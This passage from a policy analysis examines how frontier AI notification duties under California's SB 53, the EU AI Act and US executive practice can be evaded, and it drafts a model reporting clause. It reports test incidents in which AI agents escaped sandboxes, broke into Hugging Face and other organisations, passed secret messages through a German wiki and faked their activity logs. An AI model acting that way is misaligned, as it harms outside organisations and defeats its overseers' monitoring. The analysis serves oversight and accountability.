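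Training the model with ten times as many operations would bring it under the state laws, but the states might not learn much more before release. If the company sent its quarterly summary on 30 April, the next would be due on 30 July. The whole period of internal use would fall between those dates, and California could first learn of the model from the company's website, on the same day as the public.

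### Who tells the legislature

Only developers have a binding duty under these laws to report a model or an incident. None of the laws requires a president or prime minister to notify a legislature that the government has bought, tested or used a frontier model. New York's law defines the "person" it binds as an individual or nongovernmental body, so a public agency that trained its own model would have no duty to report under it.

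Legislators do receive some information second-hand. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly anonymised, aggregated report on the incidents it has reviewed. The office or the attorney general may also pass on individual reports, but neither has to. From 2028, New York's office must send a similar report to the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of two committees. The European Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, which is available to members of the European Parliament and the public alike.

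The federal order does not provide for any report to Congress. The NSA is an intelligence agency, so the general duty to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" might cover its decisions on models, but the order sets no date for telling the committees and does not specify what they should be told. In California, by contrast, if a developer reports a death in February 2027, legislators can expect to read about it in the report due in January 2028, without the company's name.

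## How have developers and governments read the AI triggers so far?

California's duties on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission could not enforce the EU's duties until August 2026. The first notable dispute over an AI release was therefore about voluntary promises, and whether an "experimental" release counts as a release.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use its new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for free, but published nothing about its safety tests, which developers normally describe in a document called a model card. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that there was no card because the company considered the release "experimental". Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought Google had broken promises it made to the US government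 and at an international summit.

The card came out 22 days after the launch and had only a brief section on safety tests, according to TIME. Google said it would publish a fuller technical report once the final version was available to everyone. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager", Fortune reported.

That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments it had agreed to at the Seoul summit in 2024. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that they objected to the company releasing the model without key safety information. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling the commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

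Google's reply did not address the complaint, which was about publishing the test results rather than running the tests. "Experimental" may describe how finished a model is, but the public could use this one from the first day and was already exposed to any risks it carried. The commitments were voluntary, so nobody had the authority to settle the matter.

If SB 53 had applied, Google would have had to publish a transparency report by 25 March. It could have tried to claim the exception for models given to outsiders mainly for evaluation, but that would be hard to justify for a free service open to everyone.

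### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It published its safety report on the model, *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), the same day. This time the dispute was about a trigger that OpenAI had written for itself, not about timing.

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and implement a safety framework, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. The law then holds each developer to the wording it chose. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to keep them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained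 that OpenAI had apparently released the model without those safeguards, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified in the safety report that the extra safeguards were needed only in narrower circumstances. Neither the attorney general nor a court has publicly ruled on the complaint.

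A company's clarification deserves little weight when the company publishes it alongside the product in dispute. The executive's account of "hostilities" in June 2011 was similarly written to fit the Libya operation. OpenAI may still have meant what it now says it meant. But if a developer can resolve ambiguities in its own framework after it has built the model, the framework restrains it only where the wording is clear.

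### From event to notice in 2026

The 2026 incidents are more serious because some involved break-ins at other organisations. The best documented began as an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. Hugging Face stopped it unaided and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report dates the company's discovery of the break-in to 20 July, and OpenAI announced it a day later.

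OpenAI's agents had also used a little-visited German wiki as a message board. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). In May, agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. On 18 June, an agent reportedly opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

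| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | Notice | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three intrusions | From April | By 30 July | Public statement on 30 July | Three to four months |
| German wiki | 11 May to 2 July | Unclear | Report to the EU by 7 September, though accounts conflict | Up to 119 days |
| RubyGems | May | Unclear | No formal report to the EU by 18 September | At least 110 days without one |
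| Medicare files | 18 June | August | Australian government told on 10 September | 44 to 74 days to discovery, 84 days in all |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Public statement on 21 July; the EU also received a report | 9 days to discovery, 1 more to the announcement |

Most of the known delay in the Medicare case came before OpenAI knew about the access. A deadline that starts at discovery, like California's, doesn't limit that part of the delay. It may even discourage developers from monitoring, since a company with weak monitoring discovers less.

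As of July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such escapes, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which warned that other developers might have had escapes they had not disclosed. In fact, models from Google and Meta had also entered other companies' systems during tests, as cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* reported in November.

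### Whether California was owed a report

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. According to KQED, no report was due because the law mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

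The second reason is weaker than it looks, because SB 53 excludes deceptive behaviour only if the evaluation was designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, and nobody had asked the models to escape or to attack another company. The agents also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local's summary of an independent investigation. That looks much like using deception to get around a developer's monitoring, which SB 53 covers even if nobody is hurt.

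A lawyer could still deny that the incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", the other condition in that part of the definition. Snow may have had this in mind. If the incident did qualify, OpenAI had to report it by 4 August, 15 days after discovering it.

The exclusion fits an April test described by KQED much better, because that test was designed to provoke the model's behavior. A researcher challenged an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a sealed-off system and then get in touch, and it did. Even in that test, however, the model went on to find a route to the wider internet.

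The state agency that receives the reports also adopted the company's narrow reading. A spokesperson defended it by saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true of an ordinary data breach, but it is a poor reason to exclude an attack that a company's own models carried out without instructions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy, and a threshold that excludes this attack leaves out some of the best evidence so far.

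State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his stricter 2024 bill would have covered the incident. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, and Wiener was running for Congress when he made the claim, so he had an interest in being proved right. OpenAI had opposed the 2024 bill. After the hack, it asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

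None of the other incidents clearly required a report to California. Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover the wiki or the intrusions at Anthropic and Meta. Opening health records is a serious breach of privacy, but SB 53's definition does not mention privacy. New York's law has almost the same definition, so similar incidents there in 2027 would raise the same argument.

### Whether the EU was owed one

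OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business association, counters that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe.

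The association has the better argument if GPT-5.6 was already on the European market when the attack began. This is uncertain, because the White House had cleared the model for a broad launch only three days earlier, on 8 July. The other model involved was unreleased, and an attack by unreleased models alone would be harder to bring under the Act, however much damage it did. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

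The attack also had to be a "serious incident". DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in that definition vague or undefined. Stolen credentials and access to a company's production database could count as serious harm to property, or as a breach of data protection duties if personal data was exposed. A signatory of the EU's Code of Practice had five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, until 25 July. A non-signatory had to report "without undue delay".

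News reports disagree about whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. On 7 September ABC Color quoted Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirming that OpenAI had sent "an incident report". The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* took this to mean a report on the wiki. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. Regnier's quoted words do not specify the incident, and he refused to give the date of the report, so he may have been talking about Hugging Face.

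The Commission confirmed that it had received no formal report about RubyGems. OpenAI disputed the facts in this case, saying that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. It said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. If OpenAI is right, no report was due. Euractiv infers from the pattern that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly. This is reasonable but unproven, because neither the wiki case nor the RubyGems case obviously involved serious harm.

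The Medicare case probably did not meet the EU definition either. The definition's fundamental-rights part refers to duties under EU law, which would not normally apply to files on Australian patients. Whether Anthropic's intrusions met the definition depends on how much harm they did and whether the models were already on sale in Europe.

### The first enforcement actions

A regulator can demand the evidence behind a developer's reading, so that reading is not final. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, 27 days after it gained the power to enforce these rules, and some of the requests dealt with the safety and security of models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a company can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and that the Office can then evaluate the model itself.

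In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other companies. Lawyers were disputing how far the Act applied, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, went further and announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. He then served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

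The suit alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled the public by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a court to order changes in the company's practices and take away any profits from the risky practices. These remedies could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

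Neither news report mentions a claim that OpenAI broke SB 53's duty to report frontier AI incidents. Such a claim would have been awkward, because another state agency had already told legislators that no report was due. The state's first major lawsuit over these incidents therefore seems to rest mostly or entirely on general rules about business conduct and public safety.

Developers have read these rules much as presidents have read the War Powers Resolution, relying on labels such as "experimental", ambiguous wording and their own account of the facts. Developers also control most of the evidence. When OpenAI let outside investigators study the Hugging Face attack, it limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

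The main difference is that an attorney general can get past such limits with a subpoena, and a judge is likely to hear the case. When members of Congress sued over wars, courts usually dismissed the cases without examining the facts. Outsiders also find AI incidents more easily than secret military operations. Hugging Face noticed the intruder in its own systems, and independent researchers exposed the activity on the wiki and RubyGems.

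Developers may also have less to lose by reporting than presidents do. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's form makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A president who cites section 4(a)(1), however, gives up his best argument against the 60-day limit.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government stopped one release itself. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed letter", which is a notice to a particular company that it needs an export licence for a product. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the Fable and Mythos models, including to foreigners on Anthropic's own staff.

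Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for finding software vulnerabilities. Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

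Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June. His letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also covered "deemed" exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Because export controls reach these releases, they could take a product away from American customers. The department read export control broadly, which gave the government power, whereas executive lawyers have read "hostilities" narrowly where the word limits the president.

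Ten days before the suspension, Trump's order on frontier AI had disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the suspension a stark contradiction of that order. However, the disclaimer covers only its own section of the order, and the Commerce Department acted under separate powers. The suspension still made the arrangement look less voluntary. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for approval before a broad release.

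There is no public record of a formal notice to Congress about the suspension, though officials may have briefed members privately. The government did not publish its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, and the public learned of it from Anthropic. Several senators later wrote to the administration with questions about its framework for testing models. The arms export law requires the president to notify Congress before approving a large sale, but not when the government blocks an AI model.

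## How could a notification trigger for frontier AI be drafted so that it is harder to avoid?

American law already requires companies in other industries to notify the government of certain events, such as incidents at nuclear plants, large mergers and cyberattacks on listed companies. These laws show which kinds of wording let a company argue that it doesn't have to notify.

### Nuclear plants, mergers and cyberattacks

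The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* gives operators one, four or eight hours to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of the events it lists. They have four hours after starting a shutdown that the plant's technical rules require, and eight hours after an event that sends a radioactively contaminated person to an outside hospital. Most of the deadlines run from "the occurrence" of the event, so an operator gains no time by debating how to classify it. Operators must also keep the NRC informed during the event, including about "plant behavior that is not understood", a phrase that would suit AI incidents well.

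Emergencies are an odd exception, because the operator's one-hour deadline starts only when it declares the emergency. But the operator must call the NRC about many lesser events whether or not it declares one. In January 2015, a winter storm cut off outside power to the Pilgrim nuclear plant, and its reactor shut down. According to the NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021), a second notice about ten hours after the first led the agency to start monitoring the plant, although the event never met the criteria for activating the emergency plan.

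The rule works less well where it relies on words of degree. One commenter told the NRC that "seriously", "significantly" and "could" led to "strenuous debates" inside companies and with the agency. Another estimated that each operator does 30 to 40 evaluations a year that end in a decision not to report. Guidance can reduce the uncertainty. Reports of lost emergency capabilities, such as communications, fell from hundreds a year to between 50 and 60 after the NRC endorsed detailed criteria in 2014. However, the criteria came from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association, so the missing reports may not all have been trivial.

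In 2018 the same association asked the NRC to drop all the non-emergency notices, arguing that the agency's inspectors at each plant hear about events anyway. The NRC replied that operators tell those inspectors voluntarily, so an inspector might not learn of a Friday night reactor shutdown until Monday. Its staff later recommended eliminating six of the triggers, including the duty to report a planned news release about a safety event (Sieracki, *50.72 Proposed Rule*). An operator can hardly miss that trigger, but being clear does not always make a trigger useful. All six were still in the regulations in July 2026.

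The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires both sides of a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, usually 30 days, before completing it. The main threshold is based on the deal's value and was $126.4 million in 2025. The maximum fine that year was $53,088 per day of violation. The duty is hard to avoid because two companies and their lawyers know about the deal, and the buyer cannot lawfully take control until the wait is over. Under the rules, the agencies must also disregard any arrangement the parties use to avoid filing.

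The merger rules are weak where they depend on the buyer's purpose. A buyer of up to 10 per cent of a company's shares need not file if it is buying "solely for the purpose of investment". The fund ValueAct relied on this exemption when it bought shares in Halliburton and Baker Hughes, two oil services companies that planned to merge. The Justice Department sued, alleging that ValueAct meant to influence both companies, and the fund paid $11 million in 2016 to settle. The government could check the fund's stated purpose against its internal documents, but Congress can seldom do the same with a president.

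In July 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its cyber rule, which gives a listed company four business days to disclose a material incident publicly. An incident is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The four days start only when the company determines that the incident is material. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, but taking longer to decide still postpones the deadline.

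Several companies used that freedom to report early, disclosing incidents under the rule before deciding whether they were material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to use a different heading for such reports. The companies probably feared being sued for hiding an attack more than the embarrassment of announcing one. Presidents have an incentive not to report under section 4(a)(1), so the same vague word could lead companies to report too often and a government to report too rarely.

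### The drafting choices

A law on frontier AI first has to define which models it covers. A compute threshold measures danger less directly than a capability test, but it is easier to apply because a company can dispute a test's design and results. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar trade-off in AI regulation generally. Specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles but adapt less well as circumstances change. The paper recommends starting mainly with principles while regulators build up expertise, but it allows for exceptions. Notification should probably be one of them, with a specific rule from the start, because regulators need the notices to gain that expertise.

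The two methods can also be combined. Anyone who used more than a fairly low number of operations would have to run the test, and anyone whose model scored high or used a much higher number of operations would have to notify. The score that triggers notification should be well below the level at which anyone would want to stop the model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends the same for an imagined government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task, with "a significant buffer" between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would pause the work.

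Congress should also write the definition of a reportable incident itself. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, warns against repeating the experience of the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. Congress passed that act in 2022, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled.

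The next choice is when the deadline starts. California's deadline does not address slow discovery, the main problem in the Medicare case. The nuclear rule starts the deadline at the event itself. That only partly suits AI, because control room instruments show when a reactor shuts down, whereas an AI agent can break into a distant server without setting off any alarm at the developer. A fairer deadline would start when anyone working for the developer has the relevant facts, or would have had them with reasonable monitoring. Any time the developer's lawyers spent classifying the event would then count toward the deadline.

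Governments have also avoided duties by splitting one course of action into episodes, as Reagan did in the Persian Gulf and Trump did with Iran. The SEC's definition of an incident includes "a series of related unauthorized occurrences", so several small intrusions can add up to a reportable one. A law on AI should group related events too, but grouping alone would create another gap, since France avoided a new vote by merging two approved operations into Barkhane. The law should therefore also require a new notice when an activity's purpose changes.

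A definition of deployment should depend on who can use a model. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" when the public could already use it, and SB 53's definition leaves out use by the developer's own staff. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that internal use matters because someone could steal a model's weights before its release, or employees could misuse the model. A model might also speed up AI research until people can no longer follow the research.

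Someone other than the party that owes a notice should be able to declare that it is due. For developers, a regulator can do this, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. For the executive, the natural candidate is the Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor that found the breach in the Bergdahl exchange. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the head of that office determine spending cuts, because an officer whom Congress can remove cannot exercise executive power. The auditor can investigate and publish a finding without raising this problem. Any loss of funds should follow automatically from the missing notice, without an order from the auditor.

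In the German AWACS case, a parliamentary minority was able to take the dispute to court. As a further safeguard, a minority of a congressional committee could likewise have the right to demand an investigation, so that the president's party could not block it.

The law should also state the consequence of failing to notify. Khan calls audits and disclosure a "detection layer" and argues that they do not bind anyone unless the law defines the consequences of a breach. A daily fine works better than a single capped one because a company that has missed the deadline still has a reason to report quickly. Presidents do not pay fines, so the closest equivalent for them is the covert action rule, which bars spending on an operation until the president has issued a finding.

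Giving notice should also burden the president as little as possible. If a notice about AI started no deadline for ending an operation, unlike a report under section 4(a)(1), presidents would have less reason to stay silent. The drawback is that Congress would learn of a use without automatically getting a vote on it.

The trigger should set an end date for any secrecy it allows. Under the covert action law, a president can keep limiting access by renewing his reasons for doing so. The SEC rule is stricter. A company can delay disclosure only if the attorney general determines in writing that it would endanger national security or public safety, and the delays come in stages that normally total no more than 120 days.

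Finally, the law needs a way to update its thresholds. The merger threshold changes every year with the size of the economy, but no comparable index exists for dangerous AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends making it possible to replace the measure as well as the number. Khan adds that changes to binding rules need public comment and published reasons, since the most technically capable company could otherwise dominate the process. The executive should not be able to change the definitions that bind it, whereas the Pentagon can change those in its directive on autonomous weapons.

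### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration that no legislature has proposed. In it, "the Agency" is a civilian regulator with technical staff, and the numbers are starting points for debate.

1. A developer must run the Agency's capability test on any model trained with more than 10^25 operations before deploying it. The Agency may repeat the test. A model is "covered" if it reaches the level the Agency has set, or if its training used more than 10^26 operations.
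2. A developer must notify the Agency 14 days before it first deploys a covered model, and again before it deploys a version trained with twice as many operations. It must report a serious event within 72 hours.
3. To "deploy" a model is to let anyone use it, including the developer's own staff, except to test it in isolation. The name of the release makes no difference.
4. A "serious event" occurs when someone copies a covered model's weights without permission, or when a covered model enters a computer system without the owner's permission or contributes to a death or serious injury. Events during tests count. Related events count as one.
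5. The president must notify the designated committees of both chambers within 48 hours after any agency first uses an AI model of any size for a high-risk purpose. He must send updates every 90 days until that use has stopped for 180 days. A new purpose needs a new notice. A report under another law does not satisfy this duty.
6. A "high-risk purpose" is proposing or choosing targets for lethal force, entering or damaging computer systems abroad, or proposing whom to detain.
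7. The time for reporting an event or a use runs from when any employee, contractor or official has the relevant facts, or would have had them with reasonable monitoring.
8. The Agency may declare that a developer's notice is due. The Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, must investigate a missing presidential notice if five members of a designated committee ask.
9. A developer must pay 0.01 per cent of its yearly revenue for each day that a notice is late. No agency may spend money on a use for which the president's notice is overdue.
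10. The president may limit a notice to the party leaders in Congress for 60 days, once. The Agency may withhold a developer's notice from the public for up to a year.
11. The Agency must review the numbers and the test in paragraph 1 every year, after public comment, and publish its reasons for any decision.

Paragraph 5 doesn't use the compute threshold, because a small specialised model can choose targets as well as a large general one. Deeks's proposed "AI Determination" would leave out uses that existing reporting laws already cover, but paragraph 5 includes them.

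### Four invented cases

In the first case, a company trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and lets its staff use it from 20 May as a "research preview". The model is well below California's threshold and no outsider can use it, so SB 53 does not require a transparency report. Under the clause, the company has to run the Agency's test before 20 May. If the model reaches the set level, notice is due by 6 May. Whether notice is due therefore depends on the test, which a company might run badly or a model might be trained to fail. The Agency can repeat the test for this reason, though it would need enough staff.

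The second case concerns a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue. During a test on 1 June, its covered model breaks into a university's computers. Nobody reads the logs. The university complains on 9 June, and the company's lawyers debate until 30 June before deciding that the break-in counts as an incident. The company reports it on 15 July.

SB 53 might not require any report, because nobody was hurt. Even if it did, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on 30 June and reported it just in time. Under the clause, the complaint gave the company the facts, so the latest possible deadline was 12 June. The report is 33 days late, and at $200,000 a day the fine is $6.6 million. If reasonable monitoring would have caught the intrusion on 1 June, the deadline was 4 June and the fine is $8.2 million, so the clause gives the company a financial reason to read its logs. A court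 would still have to decide what monitoring was reasonable, which could take years.

In the third case, the air force starts a bombing campaign on 1 March with software that proposes targets. The president reports the campaign under the War Powers Resolution but does not mention the software. A ceasefire begins on 10 April, and the bombing resumes on 20 June. The notice about the software was due by 3 March, and after that date the air force could not lawfully spend money on using the software. The 71-day ceasefire is shorter than 180 days, so the duty to send updates continues. The president can cure the breach by sending Congress one letter explaining how the military picked its targets. He probably would, because the letter does not limit the campaign.

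The clause fails in the fourth case. An intelligence agency downloads a model with published weights and runs it on a secure network. The model ranks people by their suspected importance to an armed group, and the agency passes the list to a foreign partner, which kills several of them. The agency's lawyers conclude that the model only organised information and that the partner proposed the targets, and the president sends no notice.

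Ranking people for a partner that will attack them is better read as proposing targets. But the developer doesn't know about this use, and members of Congress cannot ask the auditor to investigate a use they haven't heard of. The bar on spending has no effect if the officials who approve the spending accept the lawyers' reading. Khan points to a related gap in rules for developers, who cannot observe incidents once a model's weights are public.

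The main problem in this case is that nobody outside the agency knows the facts, and a better definition would not solve that. An official who disagrees would be the most likely source of that information. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel for technical staff to raise concerns anonymously through a representative. This would help only if the channel led outside the agency, for instance to the intelligence committees.

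### Other proposals on reporting

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report much more than the clause would require. These reports would cover current and planned training runs, dangerous capabilities, safeguards and "near misses", incidents that could have caused harm but did not. The clause covers a break-in that hurts nobody, but leaves out an escape attempt that the developer stops in time. Reports of near misses are valuable, but a 72-hour deadline for each would probably produce hurried reports about minor faults, so a quarterly summary would be better. The paper leaves open whether reports should follow a fixed schedule or a capability threshold, a question the clause tries to settle.

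The California report is less specific because it was written to set out principles for state officials. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". They favour a system for reporting harm after release and argue that existing regulators could act on many of the reports without new powers over AI. A useful addition would therefore be to let the Agency pass a report about a hospital or a power station to the body that already oversees it.

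Hastings-Woodhouse comes closest to the clause's approach. She would require reports at regular intervals, whenever "effective compute" (the number of operations, adjusted for improvements in training methods) grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows one of a list of capabilities. The reports would go to the project's board, officials in the executive branch, an internal audit team and a risk monitoring team. Congress would give the board its authority but would not regularly receive the reports. The clause would fill that gap by requiring the president to notify Congress if the government built or used such a system.

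Her emergency channel is better than anything in the clause. It follows CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Three days is too long to wait for news of a model that is still out of control on other people's computers. The clause should also require an immediate call while an event is still in progress, with the full report to follow. Nuclear operators do much the same.

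OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, which Khan examines, would cover unauthorised access to a model's weights even if nobody is injured, which makes it stronger than SB 53 in that respect. But the proposal describes reportable incidents as those "involving deployed models", which could exclude an attack by a model still being tested. It would also require a government evaluation of the most capable models before release, once the evaluating agency is ready. If the agency misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway. Khan would prefer a time-limited extension.

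The merger rules support her view. They also let a deal go ahead when the waiting period ends, but the agencies can extend the wait by demanding more information. Such a deadline need not make a review meaningless if the reviewer can pause it for a good reason.

### Objections

Better training methods will weaken any fixed compute threshold. Suppose the number of operations needed for a given ability halves every *h* months. After *t* months, a model needs only 10^26 × 2^(−*t*/*h*) operations to match one that needed 10^26 at the start. If *h* is 12, a figure chosen for illustration, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations reaches that level after about 21 months. After 40 months, 10^25 operations are enough. The capability test would cover these models at first, but after about three years some would use too few operations for the test to be required. The regulator therefore needs to carry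 out the yearly review, or the law will cover fewer and fewer of the models with this level of ability.

Frontier developers revise their models constantly, so a duty to report every version would overwhelm the Agency with trivial reports. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that companies' safety policies called for new evaluations after effective compute had grown by a factor of two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. If a developer gradually increased its training compute a hundredfold, reporting at those factors would produce six, three and two further reports respectively. The clause uses a factor of two because six further reports seems manageable.

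Incidents are harder to predict. If related events counted as one, the thousands of edits that OpenAI's agents made to a German wiki would lead to at most one report. The duty on the president might cause more trouble at first, because "an AI model of any size" could include older image-recognition software in weapons. Congress could accept one list of existing uses when the law takes effect and require separate notices only for new ones.

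**Leaks.** A detailed report could help a competitor or an attacker. Kolt and colleagues propose telling only government how a model was built, while sharing information about risks and safeguards with other developers and independent experts. Even within government, only some agencies might see the most dangerous details. This approach is sensible. An initial notice also need not include technical secrets. Leaks are a greater risk for notices about military operations. The clause lets the president report after the use has begun and tell only party leaders for the first 60 days, but one of them could still leak the information.

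**Cost.** Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so they should file few reports compared with the number the NRC handles. The Agency's costs may matter more than the developers', because without inspectors it could do little about the reports it received. The nuclear industry claimed that the NRC had never taken prompt action after a non-emergency notice. The NRC replied that such notices could lead to special inspections, of which it carried out 140 between 2006 and 2018. After both reactors at the Calvert Cliffs plant shut down in 2015, it decided within about a day to send a team.

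Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results could deter companies from rigorous testing, and suggest protecting them from legal liability that arises from taking part in reporting. The clause makes one test compulsory, but a company could still skip others. A narrow protection would help, under which a court could refuse to treat the notice as an admission of fault but the company would remain liable for the harm it reported.

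**Compelled speech.** American companies can argue that a reporting duty violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. Those reports required companies to take positions on contested subjects. A confidential notice that a model has entered someone's server is much easier to defend, because it states a fact and goes to a regulator. A duty to publish an opinion about catastrophic risk would be easier to challenge. The clause therefore requires developers to report test results and events, though a developer would probably sue anyway.

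The hardest objection to answer is that a president is harder to bind than a firm. Unlike a developer, the president directs the prosecutors, controls the classified evidence, and can claim that the Constitution allows him to withhold a notice. He could also veto the clause, as he could the war powers reforms, unless Congress attached it to something he wants.

The president's constitutional case against this clause would be weaker than his case against the 60-day limit. The executive has long accepted the reporting provisions of the War Powers Resolution, the clause would not require him to end an operation, and Congress has firm authority over spending. But a president who broke the rule would face an auditor's report and perhaps a dispute over funds, as after the Bergdahl exchange, and might accept both.

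Congress could rely less on the president by borrowing from merger law, which requires both sides of a deal to file. It could require a company that sells a model to an agency for a high-risk purpose to send the designated committees a copy of the contract. A company that didn't would face the daily fine, and the law would have to protect companies from punishment for disclosing classified terms to those committees. This would reveal many military uses of commercial models even if the president sent nothing. It would not reveal the use in the fourth case, where the agency downloaded the model and never signed a contract.
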